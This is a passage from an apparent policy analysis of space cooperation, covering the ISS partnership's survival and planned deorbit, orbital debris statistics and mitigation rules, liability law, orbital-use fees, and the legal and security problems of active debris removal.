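The planned end date for the station has also shifted. In July, the office of Denis Manturov, Russia's first deputy prime minister, spoke of a joint programme to end the station's flight in late 2030 (Interfax, *Russia, U.S. draft joint program to complete ISS project in late 2030*, 2026). By 28 October, Bakanov expected the station to come down in 2031 or 2032 (Rutkovskaya, *МКС может быть затоплена в 2031-2032 годах*, 2026). Manturov said the same day that the partners were discussing operation until 2032 (Kommersant, *Работу МКС могут продлить до 2032 года*,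 2026). American law currently lets NASA operate the station until 2030. A Senate bill, still pending in July, would extend this to 30 September 2032 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Passes Landmark NASA Authorization Act*).

### Bringing the station down

The partners cannot simply abandon the station. Drag would eventually bring it down at an unpredictable place, and its orbit passes over most of the world's population. The launching states would be liable for any damage on the ground, even if they withdrew from the station agreement. Raising the station to about 660 kilometres, where it might stay for a century, would take roughly 20 tonnes of fuel by the formula above and leave a large target for debris.

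NASA plans instead to let the orbit sink and then drop the station into a remote part of the Pacific. From an altitude of 220 kilometres, for example, a spacecraft would have to slow the station by about 50 metres per second in a short time to make it plunge into the atmosphere in the right place. That would take around seven tonnes of fuel, several times what a Progress can carry. NASA first considered using three Progress craft but decided it needed a purpose-built vehicle.

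In June 2024 NASA gave SpaceX a contract worth up to $843 million, excluding the launch, to develop the US Deorbit Vehicle, an enlarged Dragon with 46 thrusters. Congress provided $325 million towards the vehicle in 2025. Dana Weigel, who runs NASA's programmes in low orbit, said in October 2026 that it would be ready in the second half of 2028, according to Kafa's *Международную космическую станцию затопят в 2031 году* (2026). The plan still calls for Russian Progress craft as well, so the United States and Russia will have to cooperate until the station is deorbited.

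### Why the partnership survived

The usual explanations for the partnership's survival are mutual dependence, the money already spent, the safety of the crew, prestige and the station's low military value. All of them fit the station, so comparing it with a joint project that failed helps show which ones matter.

ExoMars was a European rover due to leave for Mars in September 2022 on a Russian rocket, with a Russian landing platform. ESA suspended the mission three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine and later ended its cooperation with Russia on ExoMars. Europe had spent more than a billion euros on the programme, the rover was almost ready, and a landing would have brought prestige to both sides. The mission also had little military value. These factors were not enough to save the joint project, yet the same European governments stayed in the station partnership with Russia.

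Unlike ExoMars, the station had people aboard, and each side was already running equipment that the other needed every day. The comparison cannot show which difference mattered more. But concern for the crew can explain only why nobody turns off the power during an argument. It cannot explain why governments keep agreeing to stay for several more years, because every crew member has a seat on a docked spacecraft and a government that wanted to leave could bring its people home within days.

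Neither country has anywhere else to send its astronauts, which explains the extensions better than reluctance to waste past spending. Even a government willing to write off the old station could not quickly buy a new one. Russia's departure date has moved from 2024 to 2028 to 2030 while its own new station has fallen behind schedule. The Senate bill extends the station's life to avoid a gap before commercial stations are ready.

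The lack of an alternative to the station matters more because the station brings prestige. Kelly predicted in 2022 that Russia would stay as long as it could afford to, because the station gives Putin "needed credibility domestically and internationally". The station's low military value helps mostly by limiting political opposition to the partnership. Congress moved to end the use of Russian engines on military rockets, for example, but never seriously tried to end the station partnership.

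Mutual dependence and the lack of a replacement therefore best explain why the partnership survived. But dependence also gave Rogozin something to threaten with, and it held the partnership together best when both sides would have lost a lot by leaving. If the United States had been able to run the whole station alone in 2022, it might well have done so.

### What cooperation did not prevent

The partnership did not stop Russia from annexing Crimea or invading Ukraine, although some early supporters had hoped that working together in space would improve relations on the ground. There is no sign that fear for the station affected either decision. The partnership did not protect other space projects either. In 2022 Russia withdrew its rockets from Europe's launch site in French Guiana and stopped servicing the engines it had sold to American companies, and Germany switched off its telescope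 on a Russian satellite. An AFP report in Space Daily (2025) described space as one of the last areas of cooperation amid "an almost complete breakdown in relations".

Russia has also used the station for political purposes. In July 2022 cosmonauts posed aboard with the flags of the Russian-backed separatist regions in eastern Ukraine, and NASA publicly rebuked them. If Kelly is right about prestige, the partnership has helped Putin's government while other countries tried to isolate it.

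The partnership preserved a working channel between two space agencies, although their heads did not meet in person between 2018 and 2025. When they met in July 2026, they agreed, at NASA's request, to coordinate more closely on preventing collisions between satellites. That agreement is useful and might have been harder to reach if the agencies had stopped talking, but it is a much smaller achievement than restraining a war.

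### Separate stations

No planned successor would tie the United States and Russia together as the current station does. The United States intends to rent space on stations owned and run by companies such as Axiom Space and Vast. The pending bill would require NASA to start seeking bids for two of them immediately, according to a Senate Commerce Committee summary. A commercial station would have to show for a full year that it can do the work before NASA hands it over. *What Will International Partnerships Look Like Post-International Space Station?* (Johnson, 2025) describes a wider shift from agreements between governments to partnerships led by companies. Europe owns a laboratory on the current station and has a seat on the management committees, whereas a customer renting a rack on a commercial station would have only a contract, though it could take its business elsewhere.

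Russia plans to build its own space station, which it first intended to put in an orbit over the poles. Scientific American's *Russia Quietly Changed Its Space Station Plans. Here’s What That Means* explains that this plan failed because the first module was essentially a power plant and laboratory without a toilet or a main computer, and the rocket meant to launch it had never flown. In late 2025 Russian officials said the new station would instead grow out of the Russian segment of the International Space Station. That would save money but mean starting with old hardware.

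The two governments are discussing looser links. Isaacman said the July talks touched on common technical standards for future stations, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). Manturov said the countries were willing to discuss helping each other's crews in an emergency, as Noude (2026) reports in *ISS : la Russie annonce un accord avec les USA jusqu'en 2030*. Compatible docking ports would make such a rescue possible without either side relying on the other for power or fuel. They would also make it much easier for either side to end the partnership during the next crisis, since both stations would keep working.

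## Rules for limiting orbital debris

Countries that fly separate space stations still share Earth's orbits, and a fragment of one country's rocket can destroy another's satellite. Orbital debris consists of human-made objects in orbit that no longer serve a purpose, from rocket stages to small fragments. No treaty limits how much debris a country may create. Space agencies have instead agreed on technical guidelines, and some governments have written these into their licensing laws.

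### Counting debris

The *Annual Space Environment Report* (ESA, 2026) lists 44,964 known objects in orbit at the end of 2025, with a total mass of about 15,900 tonnes. About 25,000 of them stay in low Earth orbit. Almost 17,000 of the total are satellites, working or dead, and most of the rest are fragments and rocket stages. Trackers do not know the origin of about a quarter of the objects. Launches added more than 4,000 satellites in 2025.

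Radar misses most small debris, so ESA estimates it with a model. These figures are for August 2024.

| Size | Estimated number | Likely effect of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 cm | 54,000, including about 9,300 working satellites | Can shatter a satellite into thousands of pieces |
| 1–10 cm | 1.2 million | Can disable a satellite |
| 1 mm–1 cm | 130 million | Can damage exposed parts |

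Explosions have produced more debris than accidental collisions. ESA lists 661 confirmed break-ups since 1957. Faults in propulsion systems, such as leftover fuel bursting a tank, caused 43 per cent of the break-ups in the past ten years. A single flawed design can add a lot of debris. Upper stages of China's Long March 6A rocket broke up in 2022 and 2024, both at altitudes above 790 kilometres, where fragments stay in orbit for decades. Both are among the four rocket break-ups that have left the most catalogued fragments.

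### The odds of a collision

The probability that an object hits a satellite is P = 1 − exp(−S·A·v·t). S is the number of objects per cubic kilometre, A is the area the satellite presents to them, v is their average speed relative to it, and t is the time it spends among them.

A satellite with an area of 10 square metres (10⁻⁵ square kilometres) and a relative speed of 10 kilometres per second sweeps through about 3,160 cubic kilometres in a year. Multiplying that volume by a density of 5×10⁻⁸ objects per cubic kilometre gives 1.6×10⁻⁴, or one chance in about 6,300. The exponential makes almost no difference when the result is this small. But if 10,000 such satellites never manoeuvred, they would suffer about 1.6 collisions a year between them.

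The density here is illustrative but realistic. Spreading ESA's catalogued objects evenly through low orbit would give about 2×10⁻⁸ per cubic kilometre, and popular altitudes are more crowded than average. Working satellites can usually dodge objects that radar tracks, which makes the real collision rate much lower. They cannot dodge most pieces between 1 and 10 centimetres, which outnumber the larger objects by more than 20 to one.

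The number of collisions in a region of orbit increases with the square of the number of objects there. If the number of objects doubles, each one faces twice the risk, and twice as many objects face it, so there are four times as many collisions. This assumes that the new objects share the same altitudes and do not manoeuvre. Every satellite loses the ability to manoeuvre once it fails or runs out of fuel.

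### The Kessler argument

In their 1978 paper *Collision Frequency of Artificial Satellites*, Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais of NASA predicted that collisions between satellites would create fragments, which would cause more collisions and eventually form a belt of debris around the Earth. They compared this to the way collisions between asteroids produce smaller ones, and warned that the debris could become a greater hazard than natural meteoroids. They expected the first collisions before 2000. A collision did occur in 1991, though investigators only recognised it years later.

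A simplified equation shows when debris growth sustains itself. The number of objects at a given altitude, N, changes each year by dN/dt = L + kN² − N/τ. Launches add L objects, collisions add kN² fragments, and air drag removes N/τ objects, where τ is how long an object typically stays up. If launches stop, N still grows whenever it exceeds 1/(kτ). That threshold is high at 500 kilometres, where τ is a few years, and much lower at 850 kilometres, where τ is more than a century. The equation overstates the danger because it counts all objects alike, when most fragments are too small to shatter a satellite.

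The European Space Agency (ESA) ran 100 simulations of the next 200 years and found that debris in low Earth orbit would probably increase even if nobody launched anything again. If launches, explosions and disposal continue at recent rates, the number of collisions grows exponentially. The resulting risk is four times what ESA considers acceptable, although ESA admits that its choice of threshold is subjective.

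In September, ESA (2026) said in the summary of its *Space Environment Report 2026* that the long-term effect of current activity had become ten times worse in a year. ESA had announced in May that it was still improving its model, so some of that increase may come from changes in the method. The direction of the change is much more certain than its size. The new projections look only 100 years ahead instead of 200, but the numbers of objects and collisions in low orbit still rise steeply.

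### From engineering fixes to UN guidelines

Engineers dealt with some of the worst faults before any international guidelines existed. Upper stages of the American Delta rocket kept exploding until operators began burning off the leftover fuel in 1981. Europe started emptying the tanks of its Ariane stages in 1990. Removing stored energy, including by discharging batteries, is called passivation.

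In 1993 the American, European, Japanese and Russian space agencies founded the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC), which now has 13 members, including China, India and Ukraine. Its experts began drafting guidelines in October 1999, and the members adopted them by consensus three years later, according to UNOOSA. The guidelines ask operators to:

- avoid releasing debris during normal operations, for example by using hinged lens covers instead of throwing them away
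- prevent explosions during and after a mission
- remove satellites and rocket stages from low orbit and the geostationary region when they stop working
- avoid collisions and deliberate destruction

COPUOS adopted seven similar guidelines in 2007, and the General Assembly endorsed them. They were less exact because they left out the IADC's 25-year limit on how long a dead object should stay in low orbit. The 21 guidelines COPUOS adopted in 2019 cover a wider range of activities. They ask governments to supervise operators, share orbital data and contact details, and check for conjunctions (predicted close approaches between two objects).

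### The 25-year and 5-year limits

Orbital Radar's *25-Year Rule* recounts that NASA adopted the 25-year limit in 1995 and the IADC followed in 2002. An operator can comply by flying a satellite low enough for drag to bring it down in time, or by using the last of its fuel to lower its orbit.

A dead satellite's collision risk grows with the time it stays in orbit. The satellite in the earlier example would have a 0.4 per cent chance of a collision over 25 years and 0.08 per cent over five. In 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies, cut its limit on how long dead satellites may stay in orbit to five years for those launched after September 2024. ESA adopted the same limit for its own projects in 2023. ESA also requires that a dead object's total chance of hitting anything larger than 1 centimetre stay below one in 1,000. This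 requirement restricts large satellites in crowded orbits, which can be dangerous even if they come down within five years.

The international guidelines have changed less. The fourth revision of the *Space Debris Mitigation Guidelines* (IADC, 2025) keeps 25 years as the maximum time in orbit after a mission, although operators should make that time as short as practicable. The 2023 edition of the International Organization for Standardization's debris standard goes slightly further and cites the need for lifetimes well below 25 years (ISO, 2023).

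### How licences make the guidelines binding

Governments can impose conditions when they authorise private missions under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. An American company applying for an FCC licence has to submit a plan for limiting debris. Once the FCC approves the plan, the company must follow it.

The FCC issued its first fine for debris in 2023. The television company Dish had promised to move its old EchoStar-7 satellite 300 kilometres above geostationary orbit, but the satellite ran low on fuel and got only about 122 kilometres up. Dish paid $150,000, a small sum for a satellite company, but the case showed that the FCC would enforce operators' disposal plans.

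France has had binding rules since its Space Operations Act of 2008. According to Orbital Radar's *Space Policy & Regulation*, most spacefaring nations now include some version of the guidelines in their licensing, and regulators increasingly cite the ISO standard directly. National rules can also apply to foreign companies. A foreign operator needs the FCC's permission to serve American customers, so the five-year limit applies to it too. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed a Space Act that would likewise apply to foreign operators as a condition of access to the European market.

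The rules still apply unevenly. The FCC does not license the American government's own satellites, and the government's 2019 standard practices for those satellites kept the 25-year limit. American companies therefore face a stricter rule than the American armed forces. Companies can also seek licenses in countries with lenient rules, as shipowners do when they choose where to register their ships.

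### How well operators comply

Compliance depends heavily on the satellite's size. The table uses ESA's figures for satellites in low orbit whose missions have ended since 2020.

| Mass of satellite | Meet the 25-year limit | Meet the 5-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99% | 92% |
| 10–100 kg | 88% | 67% |
| 100–1,000 kg | 92% | 88% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 57% | About 40% |

The heaviest satellites comply least often with the 25-year limit, and they would produce the most fragments. Many of the smallest have no engines but comply because they fly where drag soon removes them. Large constellations, fleets of satellites doing one job together, dominate the 100–1,000 kilogram group. Almost 90 per cent of constellation satellites work in orbits low enough for drag to remove them within 25 years. The high compliance rates therefore result as much from where companies choose to fly as from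 any effort at disposal.

Of the satellites that needed action to meet the 25-year limit, the share that met it ranged from 5 to 85 per cent over the past decade, with a rising trend. Rocket operators have improved more clearly. They now carry out controlled re-entries for more than 65 per cent of rocket stages, up from 10 per cent a decade ago.

Disposal works better near geostationary orbit, where 70 to 90 per cent of satellites reach a graveyard orbit above the busy region. One reason is probably that it takes less fuel. Climbing 300 kilometres from geostationary orbit requires a change in speed of about 11 metres per second, whereas lowering one side of an 800-kilometre orbit to 500 kilometres requires about 80. Operators also benefit directly from clearing a geostationary position, because they often want it for a replacement satellite, while most of the benefit of disposal in low orbit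 goes to others.

Even ESA has trouble meeting its own rules. ESA's *SDM compliance evolution* reports that reviews up to January 2026 found a high level of alignment in 57 per cent of the missions to which ESA contributes. That share should rise, because ESA applied its 2023 policy immediately to every mission, including some whose designs were already well advanced.

Tracking a satellite's descent does not reliably show whether its operator emptied the tanks to prevent an explosion, a step called passivation. Disposal statistics therefore leave passivation out, a major omission when explosions are the main source of debris. ESA also has to estimate how long each object will stay in orbit, and its compliance figures for past years change somewhat between editions of its report.

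### Liability on the ground

Better disposal means that more hardware falls to Earth. About 1,200 intact satellites and rocket stages re-entered in 2025. Many safety standards limit the chance that a re-entry will seriously injure or kill someone to one in 10,000. If 1,000 objects a year exactly met that standard, the expected toll would be one casualty every ten years. The total risk could therefore keep rising with the number of re-entries even if every operator complied. Barentine and Venkatesan add that the debris may land in countries that have never launched anything, particularly in the global South.

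Countries where debris lands can claim for damage under the Liability Convention without proving fault. The main test of this absolute liability came in January 1978, when Cosmos 954, a Soviet naval surveillance satellite with a nuclear reactor, scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. Canada spent almost C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed about C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without admitting liability.

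Because liability was absolute, Canada did not have to prove fault, but it still had to argue that contaminated wilderness counted as damage, which the convention defines as death, injury or loss of property. If talks fail for a year, either side can ask for a claims commission, but the commission's decision is binding only if both have agreed that it will be. No state has ever used a commission, and Canada's claim is still the only formal one made under the convention.

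### Liability in orbit

On 10 February 2009, Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, collided with Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian one, about 790 kilometres above Siberia. The collision produced around 2,000 fragments large enough to track. Neither government made a claim for compensation, which would have required proof of fault.

Fault for the 2009 collision between Cosmos 2251 and Iridium 33 was hard to assign. Russia had left Cosmos 2251 dead in a busy orbit, but had launched it in 1993, before any international guidelines on disposal existed. Only Iridium 33 could have moved out of the way, but a public forecast had predicted that the two would miss by more than 500 metres, and that day's list included closer approaches. Russia was also a launching state for both satellites, because a Russian rocket had carried Iridium 33 into orbit from Kazakhstan.

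The guidelines might make fault easier to prove. A tribunal could treat the 25-year limit as the standard of care that Sandler finds missing, and find an operator who ignored it at fault, though nobody has tested the idea. This would help only if the victim knew whose debris was responsible. Trackers cannot identify the origin of a quarter of the objects they follow, and they do not follow most fragments of a few centimetres.

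The collision changed practice more than law. Before it, the American military checked only a limited number of satellites for close approaches to other objects. Afterwards it began to screen all working satellites and warn their operators, including foreign ones.

### Charging for the use of orbits

Economists see debris as a pricing problem. Suppose N similar satellites share a band of altitudes and each has a yearly collision risk of cN, where c is a small constant. One more satellite takes on a risk of about cN and adds c to the risk of each of the N others, for another cN in total. The new satellite's owner bears only half of the expected losses it causes, before counting damage from the fragments. Companies will therefore keep launching even after extra satellites cost the industry more than they earn.

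An orbital-use fee would charge satellite owners for the collision risk they create. In a 2020 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the economists Akhil Rao, Matthew Burgess and Daniel Kaffine modelled a yearly fee on every satellite in low orbit. The best fee in their model rose by about 14 per cent a year and reached roughly $235,000 per satellite in 2040. It increased the long-run value of the satellite industry from around $600 billion to around $3 trillion, because companies launched fewer satellites and lost fewer to collisions. The economists prefer a fee to a disposal rule because even a satellite that deorbits on time can add to overcrowding while it is in orbit.

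The gain depends on every launching country charging the same rate for the same risk. If one country charged nothing, companies would have a reason to license their satellites there. Each government could keep the money it collected, so there would be no need for an international tax authority, but governments would still have to agree on the rate and trust each other to charge it. Newer spacefaring countries could object that the United States and Russia filled the orbits for free. Some governments might also see a charge for orbits as a claim to own them, although a licence fee that a country charges only its own operators seems compatible with the Outer Space Treaty.

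A flat fee on working satellites would also miss much of the danger. ESA attributes 65 per cent of the long-term risk in low orbit to spent rocket stages and another 30 per cent to dead satellites. A useful fee would have to cover rocket stages and continue after a mission ends, when the company may no longer exist. A deposit paid at launch would solve this, because the operator would get it back only once the object had come down.

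The $3 trillion estimate deserves little confidence, because it depends on guesses about demand, launch costs and collisions decades ahead, and the model simplifies how companies place and steer their satellites. The argument for charging operators is much stronger than the argument for any particular rate. Compliance near geostationary orbit supports charging them, because operators there clean up more reliably when doing so is cheap and benefits them.

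### What voluntary guidelines achieved

The guidelines gave the United States, Russia, China and Europe a common technical standard about three years after their experts started drafting. The same governments achieved much less on anti-satellite weapons. Agreement on debris was easier partly because a disposal rule applies equally to a dead spy satellite and a dead weather satellite, so nobody needs to know what either was for. Anyone with good radar can check whether a satellite came down. Following the guidelines also meant giving up little that armed forces wanted to keep. The exception was the guideline discouraging the deliberate destruction of spacecraft, which did not stop weapons tests.

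It is harder to say how much debris the guidelines prevented. Disposal has improved since 2002, but ESA links some of the improvement to constellations, whose owners have commercial reasons to fly low and replace satellites often. The fixes to the Delta and Ariane rockets came before the guidelines. The guidelines' clearest contribution was to give regulators text to use in licences, which made the advice binding without a new treaty.

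Consensus worked better for spreading a standard than for tightening it. The IADC still allows spacecraft to stay in low Earth orbit for up to 25 years after their missions end, a limit it first agreed on more than two decades ago. The FCC and ESA adopted a five-year limit, which did not require Russia's or China's consent. The guidelines also did not stop China from flying the Long March 6A again after one of the rocket's stages broke up in 2022, even though China belongs to the committee that wrote them.

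A treaty would not necessarily have worked better than the voluntary guidelines, since it would have needed the same governments' consent. The binding Liability Convention has probably changed operators' behaviour less than the guidelines have. But ESA says that compliance with the guidelines is still too low to keep low orbit usable in the long run, and that the usual target of 90 per cent successful disposal will have to rise to nearly 100. ESA says even that would not be enough, because the disposal limits do nothing about the rocket stages and satellites that their owners abandoned decades ago.

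## Removing debris made by other countries

Active debris removal means sending a spacecraft to move or deorbit an object that cannot move itself. It is the only way to remove most of the heavy rocket stages and satellites that owners abandoned before disposal rules existed. Engineers have tested most steps of a removal. But Russia and China own most of the worst objects, and a spacecraft that can remove debris can also grab a working satellite.

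### Choosing a target

A removal mission costs tens of millions of dollars, so engineers start with the objects that could create the most new debris. *Identifying the 50 statistically-most-concerning derelict objects in LEO* (McKnight, Witner et al., 2021) ranked the 50 worst in low Earth orbit. Its 19 authors included specialists from Russia and China.

Darren McKnight, of the tracking company LeoLabs, presented an updated ranking in October 2025. For an earlier draft, the team scored each object by multiplying the probability of collision in each close approach over three years by the mass involved, then adding the results. For example, a one-in-10,000 chance of a collision between objects weighing 12 tonnes in total adds 1.2 kilograms. A rocket stage launched in 2004 came first, with 283 kilograms from 341 close approaches.

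| Owner | Objects in first ranking | Objects in 2025 ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, including Soviet objects | 42 | 34 |
| China | 1 | 10 |
| United States | 0 | 3 |
| Europe | 3 | 2 |
| Japan | 4 | 1 |

Removing the 50 top-ranked objects would halve the potential for new debris in low orbit, and removing just the top ten would cut it by 30 per cent, according to Slashdot's *Removing 50 Objects from Orbit Would Cut Danger From Space Junk*. The team that ranked the objects changed its method between rankings, which probably explains part of the shift in which countries own them. But China has also left many heavy rocket stages in orbit since 2000.

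If Russia and China refused to take part, other countries could remove only six of the 50 most dangerous pieces of debris. One of the six is Envisat, a dead European satellite weighing eight tonnes, which ranks second according to heise online's *Experts identify the 50 most dangerous pieces of space debris*. Many of the Russian objects are upper stages of the Zenit rocket. They weigh about nine tonnes each, and most of them circle at around 840 kilometres.

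### Approaching and inspecting it

Ground radar can guide a spacecraft to the right region of orbit, but the spacecraft needs its own sensors to get close to an object. ADRAS-J, which the Tokyo company Astroscale built for a programme of Japan's space agency, was the first spacecraft to approach a large piece of old debris this way. Its target was a Japanese rocket stage from 2009, about 11 metres long and weighing three tonnes, with no markers or radio to help a spacecraft find its way to it.

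Ex Terra's *JAXA taps Astroscale for Commercial Removal of Debris Demonstration Program* gives the dates of the approach. ADRAS-J launched on 18 February 2024. On 9 April it began navigating from several hundred kilometres away, using only the direction of the stage. A distant object appears as only a dot in a camera image, so the spacecraft had to work out the distance from how the direction changed as it manoeuvred. A week later it was close enough to compare its images with a model of the stage, and on 17 April it came within several hundred metres.

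ADRAS-J later flew around the stage at 50 metres and came within 15 metres of it. The spacecraft automatically aborted one approach, and its operators recovered and tried again (Astroscale, 2026). Its photographs of the fitting that had once held the rocket's satellite showed no significant damage. The follow-up mission, ADRAS-J2, is supposed to grip the stage by that fitting.

### Matching the tumble and capturing it

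Dead objects usually tumble. To stay in front of the same spot on one, a spacecraft has to circle the object as fast as it turns. This takes a constant inward acceleration of ω²r, where ω is the rate of turning in radians per second and r is the distance. At 15 metres from an object that turns one degree per second, the acceleration is about 0.0046 metres per second squared. An hour of circling would use enough fuel to change the spacecraft's speed by 16 metres per second. ClearSpace-1, a planned European removal craft, will have only enough fuel for a total change of 350 metres per second over its whole mission.

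A spacecraft needs four times the acceleration to keep up with an object that turns twice as fast, so it may be easier to slow the object first. Astroscale's British branch plans to slow its target by directing thruster exhaust at it, according to the company's *UK ADR Mission Development on Track to De-risk Key Technologies*.

Engineers have tried several ways of making contact:

- **Net.** In September 2018 RemoveDEBRIS, a mission led by the University of Surrey, fired a net over a small satellite it had released about seven metres away. A net copes well with tumbling, but the mission flew it without a tether and so did not test towing.
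- **Harpoon.** In February 2019 RemoveDEBRIS fired a harpoon into a panel that it held out on a 1.5-metre boom. A harpoon could break pieces off a real target.
- **Magnet.** In August 2021 Astroscale's ELSA-d released a 17-kilogram satellite fitted with a metal plate and caught it again. In January 2022 it released the satellite a second time and held position about 30 metres away for several hours before thrusters failed. It returned to within 159 metres that April but did not catch the satellite again.
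- **Arm.** ClearSpace-1 will close several arms around its target before gripping it, which should stop the target from bouncing away.

China has gone furthest in removing a real dead satellite. Its SJ-21 spacecraft docked with a defunct BeiDou navigation satellite and pulled it out of geostationary orbit on 22 January 2022. SJ-21 left the satellite in an orbit ranging from 290 to 3,100 kilometres above the geostationary belt and had returned close to the belt by 26 January, according to Breaking Defense's *China’s SJ-21 ‘tugs’ dead satellite out of GEO belt* (2022).

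### Bringing it down

Lowering a heavy stage takes a lot of fuel. Parts of a nine-tonne stage would survive re-entry, so the spacecraft removing it should drop it into an empty stretch of ocean. Lowering one side of an 840-kilometre orbit to 50 kilometres requires a change in speed, Δv, of about 220 metres per second. The fuel needed is m(1 − e^(−Δv/u)), where m is the total mass at the start and u is the exhaust speed. With a total mass of 10 tonnes and an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, that is about 700 kilograms, more than the 600 kilograms ClearSpace-1 will weigh with its tanks full.

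ClearSpace-1 can be this small because its target is a 95-kilogram satellite, PROBA-1. It will lower the satellite's orbit far enough for drag to bring it down within five years. The original target was a piece of a European rocket, but other debris hit it in August 2023 and made the mission too risky (Steimle, Woicke and Metrailler, 2024). The German company OHB leads the project for ESA, and its presentation *ADRIOS ClearSpace-1* (2026) lists launch for the second quarter of 2030 and re-entry for 2034.

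Astroscale (2026) plans to launch ADRAS-J2 sooner, between April 2027 and March 2028, on a rocket from the German company Isar Aerospace, which had yet to reach orbit when Payload reported the deal. A British mission is due to remove two dead satellites by the end of 2028. But the UK Space Agency missed its March 2026 target for awarding the contract and still hadn't awarded it in mid-July, according to European Spaceflight's *UK Misses Deadline to Award Contract for Space Debris Removal Mission* (2026).

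Japan, Britain, ESA and China all chose targets that they own or license for their debris-removal missions. These missions can show that the technology works, but not whether one country will let another remove its debris. The nearest precedent was in November 1984, when the Space Shuttle brought home two stranded communications satellites, one of them built for Indonesia. Insurers had paid the owners and taken over the satellites, so they had a financial reason to agree to the retrieval, but nobody has a similar stake in a spent rocket stage.

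### How a removal craft could attack a satellite

In some ways a working satellite is an easier target than a dead one. It holds steady instead of tumbling, and an attacker doesn't need a firm grip or a safe way to bring it down. Bending an antenna or covering a camera could be enough to disable it. Exhaust used to slow a rocket stage's tumbling could also set a working satellite spinning.

A working satellite can move out of the way, though, and removal craft approach slowly. ClearSpace-1's schedule allows about eight weeks between closing in on PROBA-1 and capturing it. An attacker willing to risk a crash could move faster. The risk also depends on the capture method, since an arm built for unprepared debris could grip almost anything, while a magnet needs a plate on the satellite to hold.

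An inspector who examined a removal craft before launch would find cameras, thrusters and an arm whether its owner meant to clear debris or attack satellites. This is a clear case of what Vaynman and Volpe call low distinguishability. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026) cites SJ-21 as an example of Chinese "inspection and repair" systems that could also be weapons. The Space Force has an interest in stressing foreign threats, but the description is fair and would fit Western craft equally well. Astroscale's British branch will also operate Orpheus, a pair of satellites flying in close formation to monitor threats in orbit for the United Kingdom, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *Astroscale UK Completes Critical Design Review for 'Orpheus' Space Domain Awareness Mission* (2026). OHB's presentation on ClearSpace-1 lists the mission's relevance to dual-use applications as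 an advantage.

A spacecraft's behaviour reveals more about its purpose than its hardware does, but observers still disagree about how to interpret it. In March 2025 American officials said that China was practising "dogfighting" in space. Raju (2026) points out in *Space security governance* that all five spacecraft belonged to China and that nothing showed they were preparing for combat. Later that year an American satellite approached a British one, and American and French spacecraft manoeuvred close to each other. Those approaches caused less alarm because both owners had agreed to them. Consent is therefore the most useful sign that an approach is peaceful, and the owner of the approached spacecraft can confirm it publicly.

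### Why the owner has to agree

The law also requires the consent of the state that registered the object, because that state's jurisdiction under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty never lapses. In *Barriers and Gateways to Cleaning Up Earth Orbit*, Newman and Cheney (2023) contrast this with the law of the sea, under which an owner can abandon a wreck and a crew that rescues someone else's ship can claim a reward. Space law has no equivalent of either rule. It is also unclear who decides whether a satellite is dead, and the owner might say it hopes to repair the satellite.

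*Responsibilities and Legal Concerns in the Governance of Active Space Debris Removal* (Long and Huang, 2023) identifies two ways to remove debris without the owner's consent. One is for the UN Security Council to declare the debris a threat to peace and authorise its removal. But Russia, China and the United States can each veto this, and together they own 47 of the 50 objects in McKnight's latest ranking.

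A state could also plead necessity, a defence in international law for acts that would otherwise be unlawful. It would have to show that removal was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. Most of the worst objects pose small risks that add up over decades, so the danger is hard to call imminent. A specific collision forecast might qualify, but such forecasts usually come only days before the predicted collision, and a removal takes months.

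### Liability and secret designs

Liability would give even a willing owner and remover reasons to hesitate. Suppose a Japanese craft grips a Russian rocket stage, the stage bursts, and a fragment destroys a French satellite. France would have to prove fault, but that would be easier after a botched capture than after decades of neglect. The Space Review notes that the launching states involved in a removal are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. Russia would also remain liable if the stage hit someone on the ground, even if it was not at fault. Both countries may therefore run less legal risk by leaving the stage in orbit, even though this is worse for everyone else.

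The remover also needs information about the target, such as its shape, its strongest points and any fuel left in its tanks. Export controls may prevent the owner from sharing some of this. Newman and Cheney warn that a party that provides too little information could be at fault for an accident. An inspection like ADRAS-J's can supply some of the missing information, but a camera cannot show whether a tank is still under pressure.

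A design bureau in Soviet Ukraine developed the Zenit stages, so anyone removing them might need permission from Russia and drawings from a Ukrainian company while Russia and Ukraine are at war. The Wolf Amendment would restrict any bilateral arrangement between NASA and China to remove Chinese stages.

### Agreements, notice and observation

A written agreement between the owner and the remover would solve the basic legal problem. Long and Huang suggest transferring jurisdiction over the object to the remover, and cite the Netherlands' transfer of registered satellites as a precedent. Luxembourg told the UN in 2026 that it had agreed with Britain on their responsibilities when a satellite is transferred, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. Such agreements show that the paperwork is manageable, but they are much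 easier to reach between friendly countries. A transfer also does not end the original launching state's liability, so the two sides would still have to decide how to split any compensation.

Advance notice would help third countries that might otherwise mistake a removal for an attack. Raju notes that international law imposes no explicit duty to announce a close approach or keep a minimum distance. A vague promise to give notice would add little. China and the Philippines agreed in January 2023 to set up a notification system for rocket launches, but debris kept falling in Philippine waters, and in August 2025 the Philippine government was still asking for better warning of where debris would land. A useful removal notice would name the target, the dates, the closest planned distance and a contact who could stop the approach.

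Outside observers can check whether an operator does what it announced. The American company ExoAnalytic Solutions followed SJ-21 with telescopes and reported when SJ-21 released the BeiDou satellite. But the company lost sight of SJ-21 for several hours around the docking, because its telescopes cannot work in daylight. It could also report only SJ-21's movements, and Todd Harrison, an analyst at a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that China's plans for the technology remained a matter of judgement.

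Technical standards would make those movements easier to interpret. The International Organization for Standardization published general principles for servicing missions in 2022. More detailed rules could require a craft to stop at set distances until both control centres approve the next step, and to follow paths on which it would drift safely past the target if its engines failed. ClearSpace-1 will use such paths for part of its approach. If most operators followed the same steps, observers would notice a craft that skipped one. An attacker could still follow the rules until the last stop, so standards would give some warning but little protection.

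### Borrowing from the station agreement

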